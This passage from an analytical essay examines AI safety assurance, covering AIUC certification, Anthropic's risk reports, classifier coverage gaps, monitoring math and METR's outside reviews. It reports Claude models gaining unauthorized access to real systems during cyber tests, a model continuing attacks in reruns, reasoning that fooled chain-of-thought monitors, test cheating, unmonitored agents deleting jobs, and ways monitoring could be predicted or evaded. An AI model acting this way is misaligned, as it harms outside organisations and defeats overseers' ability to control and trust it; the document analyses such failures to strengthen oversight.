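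Outsiders must test the additional high-risk outputs that a company lists in its catalogue of risks, so Larkspur could bring the classifier into the tests by listing help with pathogens there. But Larkspur decides whether to list it, and a company that doubts its classifier has the most reason not to.

AIUC could reasonably answer that most certified agents do ordinary office work, such as answering customers or checking accounts, and that their buyers worry about leaked data and wrongful refunds. Testing for help with pathogens requires scarce experts and careful handling of dangerous information, and it may be more efficient to test the underlying model once than to test every product that uses it. This is a fair defence for a customer service agent running on another company's model, but not for a general chatbot like Larkspur's, whose users can ask about anything.

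### A standard-setter with a stake in insurance

AIUC wants to sell insurance as well as certificates. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that it launched with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has since announced an insurance policy for its agents. Its AIUC-1 certification made the policy possible, according to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

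AIUC therefore writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance that certificates make possible. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC could lose customers for both its certificates and its insurance if its tests are strict.

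In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, present the combination of standards, audits and insurance as a strength, with all three forming one system for building confidence in AI. They argue that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case. Instead of letting developers pick their auditors, it proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their judgements of risk.

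The argument is convincing only for whoever pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC's stake in the insurance is a commission on policies that a partner insurer underwrites. If the commission were 15%, AIUC would earn $15,000 when it certified an agent and the customer bought a policy with a $100,000 premium. If the agent then caused a $5 million loss, the insurer would pay the claim and AIUC might lose nothing immediately. AIUC would still suffer if bad certificates drove the insurer away, so it has some reason to be careful, but a weaker one than its founders suggest.

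AIUC discloses in its filing that it benefits commercially when more companies adopt outside assurance. It recommends that certificates inform a bank's judgement without replacing it, and that banks remain free to use other frameworks. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC itself, because if it tests most agents with similar scenarios, a trick missing from them could work against many certified products at once.

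Insurance is also a poor incentive for preventing the worst harms, even when the insurer does the testing. If Larkspur's policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a failure costs $10 million or kills thousands of people. The insurer would have good reason to test for wrongful refunds, which are common enough to affect its profits, and much less reason to pay experts to attack a pathogen filter.

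## Tracking whether controls keep working

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes misuse classifiers that did not run on part of the company's traffic for about eleven months. Attacks on the public product would not have exposed this gap, because the classifiers ran there. Finding it required comparing the traffic the classifiers ran on with the traffic they should have run on.

### Eleven months without a filter

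The gap was in Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block biological weapons content in May 2025, but did not run those classifiers on the platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

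The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received nothing, and anyone looking for a dangerous conversation later would have had to search the raw transcripts. Larkspur's outage in March left a nine-day gap in its logs, but Anthropic's logs showed no drop that anyone could notice because coverage of the platforms had been zero from the first day.

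Broader checks also missed the gap. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic listed classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty among its safeguards, but it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. Anthropic (2025) was citing its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in August 2025, while the gap was open. The first audit came too early to find the gap, since Anthropic had announced the certification in January 2025. A later surveillance audit could have found it only if the certificate's scope included the platforms.

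After discovering the problem, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

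This is decent evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it is weakest for red-teaming conversations, where it matters most. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's conversations would have looked like any other red-teaming. By the formula for clean samples, 30 transcripts without a problem are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a problem in up to 9.5% of the group. The review also depended on Sonnet 5's catch rate, since staff had no reason to open a transcript that Sonnet 5 had passed.

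Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from "very low" in the February report. These judgements are compatible because an error that lasts eleven months is evidence about the organisation that made it, even if it causes no harm. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's view that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The August report also raised its separate rating for harm from misaligned models from very low to low. METR, an outside evaluation group, later reviewed that part.

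In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had gone around the classifiers without needing a clever prompt.

### Coverage multiplied by catch rate

If a classifier examines 85% of traffic and catches 99% of the harmful cases it examines, it catches about 84% of all harmful cases (0.85 × 0.99). Out of 1,000 harmful cases, it does not examine 150, and it misses eight or nine of the other 850. Making the classifier perfect would raise the total by less than one percentage point, while extending it unchanged to 95% of traffic would raise it by almost ten.

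The 84% is right only if harmful cases are equally common in examined and unexamined traffic. A more general formula treats each route to the model separately. If h is the share of all harmful cases that arrive by a route, v is the share of those cases that the classifier examines, and c is the share of the examined harmful cases that it catches, then the overall share it catches is the sum of h × v × c over all routes. If the unexamined 15% of traffic carries 40% of the harmful cases, the classifier catches only 59% of them (0.6 × 0.99), although its reported coverage would still be 85%.

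Companies often choose partial coverage because monitoring costs money. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitors its staff's use of its models. For the most common coding agents, one monitor examines a 25% sample of the outputs in which the model might take an action with real consequences. Anthropic samples 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

Sampling catches repeated behaviour much better than single acts. If the monitor picks outputs independently, an agent that takes ten harmful actions has a 94% chance of having at least one examined under 25% sampling (1 − 0.75^10), and a 2% chance under 0.2% sampling. If the agent needs to succeed only once, as when copying a secret file, the chance equals the sampling rate.

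A second filter then discards common false alarms, and staff read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, this filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's evaluations it also discarded most of the genuine ones. Each stage can miss harmful actions, so the losses compound. With 25% sampling, a first monitor that catches 90% and a second filter that keeps half of the genuine alarms, staff would see 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 11% of harmful actions.

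Anthropic also acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the unmonitored uses. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of review. That wouldn't catch many individual acts, but neither a model nor an employee could count on any output escaping review.

### Two searches through old transcripts

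Anthropic had a different coverage problem when it searched for past incidents. According to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, it began reviewing transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems.

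The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

The first search had also left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic (2026) explains that staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

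Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many. A first pass picked out the 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

The second search is far more convincing than the first, mainly because it found all four known incidents, which gave Anthropic a rough check on the catch rate. The check is limited because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four one time in twenty. The search's designers also knew what those four incidents looked like. The first pass would have removed any incident that left no sign of internet access before Claude read anything.

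Anthropic also ran its monitors on the known incidents to see which would have raised an alarm. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But models in cybersecurity tests normally run without those classifiers, so none of the three incidents was covered.

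In a worse result, Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) after the event, missed what Anthropic considers the most serious incident. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitors treated that description as true. A search that uses one Claude model to review another's transcripts could fail in the same way. As in tests of agents, the remedy is to judge the model's actions rather than its explanations.

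### Indicators with thresholds

These failures lasted for months partly because no measurement crossed a threshold that required anyone to act. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., SaferAI, 2025) borrows a remedy from other industries. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, is a measurable sign of danger. A key control indicator, such as a catch rate, is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. The company decides how much risk it will accept, then sets paired thresholds so that when the risk indicator reaches a given level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one.

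Anthropic has at least one numerical risk indicator. Its internal test CoBench measures how many past technical problems a model can trace to their cause, excluding those an earlier model already solved reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz.

For Larkspur's pathogen classifier, a set of indicators might look like this, with invented thresholds:

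| Indicator | Kind | Threshold | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chatbot's score on a test of expert help with pathogens | Risk | 50% or more | No release until every control indicator below meets its threshold |
| Share of conversations with a classifier verdict, for each route | Control | Below 99.9% in any hour | The software blocks unscreened conversations on that route |
| Catch rate on test cases, for the weakest kind of trick | Control | Below 90% | Engineers repair the classifier within a week or restrict the chatbot |
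| Share of serious alarms that a person reads within a day | Control | Below 95% | Larkspur adds reviewers or limits access |

Tracking the measure in the second row would have ended the March outage within an hour, and tracking the others would not have helped. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose what it measures, so Larkspur could be certified while tracking the measure in the last row but not the one in the second.

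Fixing thresholds in advance matters because people find reasons to excuse a result once they have seen it. Anthropic updated two of its danger thresholds in its August report. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and the report says current models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Those models would arguably have met the old threshold.

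Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise a commitment made in advance means little. But Mowshowitz grants that a company would never dare to write a strict rule if it could never relax it. A reasonable compromise would be to let a company change a threshold only when no model is close to it, and to keep the old threshold for any model already in testing.

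Thresholds also stop working when models score so close to a test's maximum that it can no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI research ability have saturated in this way. A risk indicator based on a saturated test will stay the same even if the next model is more dangerous.

A 2026 NIST report on the obstacles to monitoring AI systems after release distinguishes several kinds of monitoring, including checks on whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is running and whether it is secure against attack. At Larkspur, a chart of server uptime would have shown the March outage but not the split questions. A company that reports only that its classifier is "monitored" could mean any of these kinds of monitoring.

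### Catastrophes are too rare to count

For the worst harms, it would take too long to find out whether controls work by seeing whether disasters become less frequent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's report treats 0.2% a year as a high estimate of the risk from well-resourced groups making new biological weapons, though he considers that estimate too low. A control that halved that risk would raise the chance of a decade without such a catastrophe from 98% to 99%. By the formula for clean samples, ruling out a risk of 0.2% a year at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe.

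Companies can record near misses instead. A useful record would include every outage, wrong setting, unscreened route and unauthorized login, even if no harm followed. Anthropic's August report describes several such events. In one, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without biological classifiers to block harmful use. In another, a filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models.

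The most informative entries in such a record are probably how long each failure lasted and who found it. Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. A company can use the time from failure to discovery as a control indicator, and can calculate it from a few events even if none of them was catastrophic.

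Near misses also have weaknesses as evidence. The common ones may have little to do with the rare accident that kills people, so a company could halve its wrong settings without reducing the main danger. Staff also have to report near misses, and they will report fewer if managers punish whoever was responsible.

Planted test cases let a company check a control even when real harmful cases are scarce. Larkspur could send one harmful test conversation through every route each hour and raise an alarm whenever the classifier misses three in a row. It would notice a complete outage in about three hours, and a classifier with a 95% catch rate would set off a false alarm on each route about once a year. Larkspur could also detect more gradual declines by counting misses over a month. Of the 720 test cases sent through a route in 30 days, the classifier would miss about 36 at a 95% catch rate and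 about 86 at 88%.

A planted test case on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have exposed the gap on the first day. But people plant tests on the routes they have listed, and Anthropic hadn't counted those platforms as a source of risk. So the list of routes has to come first, and it should be based on a source the safety team doesn't control, such as billing data or server records of everyone who can reach a model. Planted cases also measure the catch rate only for tricks the testers already know.

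### What would have happened without the control

Introducing a classifier in stages gives a partial measure of how much harm it prevents, which logs of blocked questions can't provide. Larkspur could switch on an improved classifier for another randomly chosen tenth of its users each week and compare them with the users who were still waiting. It should keep the old classifier running for those still waiting, so that the experiment leaves nobody unprotected. The comparison needs an outcome that doesn't come from either classifier. For instance, experts could read a random sample of the conversations that each version passed, without knowing which version had screened them.

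Even when harm is fairly common, the experiment requires experts to read many conversations. In Larkspur's first year, about one in 486 of the conversations that the classifier passed was harmful. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that halved this rate, experts would have to read about 23,000 conversations from each group, which would take around 1,500 hours in total at two minutes per conversation. Users assigned to the new classifier may also open a second account and be placed in the other group, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. The experiment would also measure only harmful answers, not whether anyone would have acted on them.

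Researchers have a better option when they want to control a model, because they can rerun it from the same point. In its study of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic restarted models partway through the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and compared what they did next. Clues that an attack was unauthorized made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5 mostly continued when staff made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

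The reruns also showed that one good outcome may have been luck. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which an incident log would have recorded as a success. On most of the reruns, the model continued the attack.

The review found no clear misuse during Anthropic's eleven-month gap without a classifier, but this does not show that the classifier is unnecessary. The people on the platforms were there to do paid work, and somebody looking for help with a weapon would more likely have tried the public product, where the classifier was running.

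### Better detection finds more incidents

The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The July edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. The increase could be good or bad news, because it could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or stricter enforcement. The total also combines violations of several policies, including rules about which regions may use the service.

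A count of detected incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that the company detects. If Larkspur detects 40% of 1,000 harmful conversations one year and 80% of 750 the next, its published count rises by half, from 400 to 600, even though the true number fell by a quarter.

If Larkspur runs the same planted cases through its detector in both years, it can estimate how much the catch rate changed and correct the count. It can also run this year's detector on last year's stored conversations, so that both counts come from the same detector. If the company published how many conversations it searched, outsiders could at least see whether it had looked harder.

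The trend in incidents also depends on whether they are dated by discovery or by occurrence. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents were all discovered in July and August 2026, but at least two occurred in the first half of the year. Listing them by discovery date makes that half look free of such incidents. A trend in recent incidents almost always looks better than it should, because some have not been discovered yet.

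Regulators and customers can make the problem worse by punishing companies for high incident counts. Casar's office complained in its letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would have caught the incidents, which is a fair criticism. But Anthropic found them by searching, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Customers who want to compare two companies' incident counts should first ask each one for its coverage and catch rate.

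### Several controls change at once

After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added monitoring, hardened its model training and testing environments, set conditions for outside partners and extended its pre-release tests. It also released newer models. If next year passes without a similar incident, nobody will know which change was responsible. Making these changes together is still right in an emergency, because delaying a repair to get a cleaner measurement would be irresponsible.

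Developers can separate some of the effects of different changes afterwards. Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models roughly 30%. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the behaviour, but when staff added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the biased reasoning became less common on a separate test. Because that experiment changed one thing at a time, it is better evidence that the exercises help than the improvement between models is.

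Larkspur could do something similar with stored conversations. Suppose that in June it replaced both its classifier and its chatbot's underlying model. It takes 1,000 harmful requests from its files, runs them through all four combinations and counts the dangerous answers that get out:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 50 | 15 |
| New classifier | 20 | 10 |

The new classifier prevents 30 dangerous answers with the old model but only five with the new one, because the new model refuses most of the same requests by itself. The classifier's effect therefore depends on the model, and it would grow again if Larkspur switched to one that refused less. If Larkspur also began checking customers' identities in June, replaying stored requests could not show how the checks changed who makes requests.

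Retesting after every change would keep the table up to date, but it is hard to decide what counts as a change. A new model does. Anthropic's gap, however, came from a flag, and a company that retests only after model releases would not have checked it. New routes, vendors and exemptions should also trigger a retest, as should the new tools and permissions on AIUC's list.

Some failures occur without any change that would trigger a retest. Mowshowitz recounts another case from the August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents, which ran unmonitored because of old instructions and had access to very sensitive resources. They drew attention only by deleting other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Since nobody had altered the old instructions, only a test on a fixed schedule could have caught the failure.

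### When a measure becomes a target

When an indicator becomes a target with consequences attached, people have a reason to improve it by whatever means is easiest, and it tends to lose its meaning. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If Larkspur pays its safety team for clearing alarms quickly, the team can meet the target by making the classifier less sensitive. If the target is a high catch rate on a fixed set of test cases, engineers will learn those cases.

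Models in training can do the same without anyone intending it. Anthropic relies on reading its models' chain of thought to catch bad behaviour, so it tries to keep that reasoning hidden from the process that scores a model's work during training. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful as a warning.

Anthropic found that the reasoning had leaked into scoring anyway. Its estimates of the share of training episodes affected, quoted by Mowshowitz, range from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes the leak damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview, though it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. It had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

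The usual protection is to keep some tests hidden from the people and models they measure. A separate team at Larkspur could write a second set of harmful conversations, keep it from the engineers, and report only the overall catch rate. If the classifier's score on the engineers' own set climbs from 90% to 98% while its score on the hidden set stays at 88%, the engineers have fitted the classifier to their own cases. Each time engineers see which hidden cases got through and use them to repair the classifier, it learns those cases, and the separate team has to write new ones.

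## What outside reviewers found with inside access

A hidden test set keeps Larkspur's engineers from gaming the test, but outsiders still have to trust Larkspur to report the score accurately. A company can address this by giving outsiders access to internal material. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all using material the public couldn't see.

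These reviews are case reports about one reviewer and one company, Anthropic. They mostly concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The controls they examine are therefore Anthropic's tests and monitoring of its own models, not its filters on customers.

### Who saw what, and who could cut it

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous action by a misaligned model that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers whether that model could automate research. The last two reviews cover parts of Anthropic's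 August 2026 report.

| Review | Main non-public evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, written answers, one employee interview | Check for confidential information; changed nothing | Low |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; one point reworded | Very low but not negligible |
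| Spring 2026, automated research | Survey questions, internal monitoring results, another internal review | Veto and redaction; neither used | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the risk report only | Veto and redaction; neither used | Probably low |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information; used heavily | Low, but an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

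Anthropic could have blocked at least three of these reviews. For the spring 2026 and March 2026 reviews, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if nothing had been published. That is a useful protection, but a company can also influence a review without blocking it. For a shorter evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

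METR broke Anthropic's arguments into separate claims. In the first three reviews, it rated whether Anthropic had supplied enough information for each claim, whether the reasoning supported it, and whether METR agreed. METR often agreed with a claim while finding the argument for it poor. In March 2026, it agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims it rated about Opus 4.6, but found significant problems in the reasoning for eight.

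METR was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It suspected that the model could tell the test scenarios were artificial. Other testing had also revealed misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, the model cheated in more than 10% of its attempts on one of METR's own sets of long software tasks.

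### What METR learned by asking again

At the start of its first review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic's monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who had simply filed the completed checklist would have recorded a false assurance, even if nobody had lied.

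METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for successive models, which were important to the argument that the models were similar.

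In March, Anthropic privately told METR that there were flaws in its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

The survey behind the research claim is an example of how much a summary can leave out. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on 16 employees' opinions about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could. METR obtained the survey questions and a summary of what happened after the employees answered.

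Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. After Anthropic followed up with these five, four gave answers below the threshold. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. Asking only the people with worrying answers to reconsider could only make the result more reassuring, though the follow-up may have been innocent, and METR had no reason to think it put strong pressure on anyone.

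The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" would not have supported a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

METR also found gaps in coverage. Anthropic had scanned the exercises it trains models on for any that reward seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises. Staff had given those a basic check by hand, which reassured METR considerably. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% to closer to 100%. The 25% sampling that Anthropic reported in August is a different measure, but it is still far from complete.

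In separate exercises, METR red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents internally, looking for ways to get past them.

Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can expose a gap before the reviewer sees any of it, as happened with the fourth incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### The October 2026 review

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

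The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that methods like those it used would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The August report helps explain why METR could agree with the conclusion and still be dissatisfied. Anthropic made eight claims, including three main lines of defence: its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely to run through all their behaviour, and safeguards would probably prevent the harm anyway. But for that kind of hidden misalignment, Anthropic claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So Anthropic didn't expect the controls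 to be dependable if the first two claims failed.

This was also a light review, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but none to its conclusions. Reviewers who read a company's private account of its monitoring can find weaknesses in the design, and sometimes admissions of failure, but they can't establish operating effectiveness because they haven't chosen which days to inspect or looked at the logs.

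### How a right conclusion can rest on weak evidence

Suppose Larkspur's chatbot knows too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen. An auditor would be right to report that the risk is low, even if the misuse classifier had been switched off all year, because the low risk comes from the chatbot's limited knowledge. If Larkspur then releases a chatbot with expert knowledge of biology, the auditor's conclusion will immediately be out of date, and nobody will know whether the classifier works.

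Misalignment is harder to assess, because a model with a hidden goal may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. An assessment comes out clean 95% of the time if there is no such goal, and 80% of the time if there is one. After a clean result, the reviewer's suspicion should be:

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 8.6%

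The model passed, but the result hardly tells the reviewer anything because a model with a hidden goal would usually have passed too.

The overall risk could still be tiny. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk is then 8.6% × 1% × 50%, or about one in 2,300. If a newer model has a 50% chance of being that capable, and the evidence about its goals and the safeguards is still as poor, the risk rises to about one in 47. All these numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which part of the argument keeps the risk estimate low.

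METR relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's reports. In its March summary, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own test results and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research.

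A reviewer can reasonably use such evidence, and several weak pieces supporting the same conclusion can together make a good case. But a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have weeks of public use to look back on.

### Evaluators with desks and laptops

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

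EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, but kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic announced the details of the arrangement on 15 October. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that the employees' access is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

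Inside access should help most with testing operating effectiveness. Reviewers who can search internal systems can choose which records to read instead of waiting for the company to select them. They might have caught Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap if they had thought to compare the routes into a model with the routes that a classifier screens. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

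METR's November work gives an early indication of what deeper access produces. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

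The outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

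Access to the private version of the August report showed that Anthropic's public statement about its research speed was accurate but made an uncertain estimate sound reassuring. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

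Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down.

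The redactions are still a problem because, according to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert can't check METR's interpretation without seeing that evidence. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

Earlier redactions had mattered much less. In March, METR examined the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its own report and thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the four companies redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. Deeper access seems to have made redaction a bigger problem, perhaps because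 the most useful evidence about a company's research is also the most useful to its competitors.

### Four levels of assurance

"METR reviewed it" could mean that someone read a document or that several people spent eleven weeks inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026 to make such differences clear. At higher levels, auditors get more access and take less on trust, so they can support stronger conclusions. The last column applies the levels to Larkspur's classifier.

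| Level | Access | What the auditor still has to assume | What the auditor could conclude about Larkspur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited non-public information, for a fixed period | The company's information is mostly accurate and complete | The evidence Larkspur supplied supports its claim about the classifier |
| 2 | Much fuller access to internal evidence, across the organisation as well as the product | The company isn't hiding important evidence | The classifier ran and performed as claimed, according to records the auditor selected and checked |
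| 3 | Deep access that continues over time | Very little that the auditor can't check independently | The claim still holds, and a serious omission is unlikely |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | As little as possible about the company's honesty | The claim would hold up even if Larkspur had tried to deceive the auditor |

Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty, whose parties may not trust each other at all. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers now and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible because they would need methods that don't exist in a usable form, such as ways to confirm that a company has shown an auditor all its models and hasn't altered its logs.

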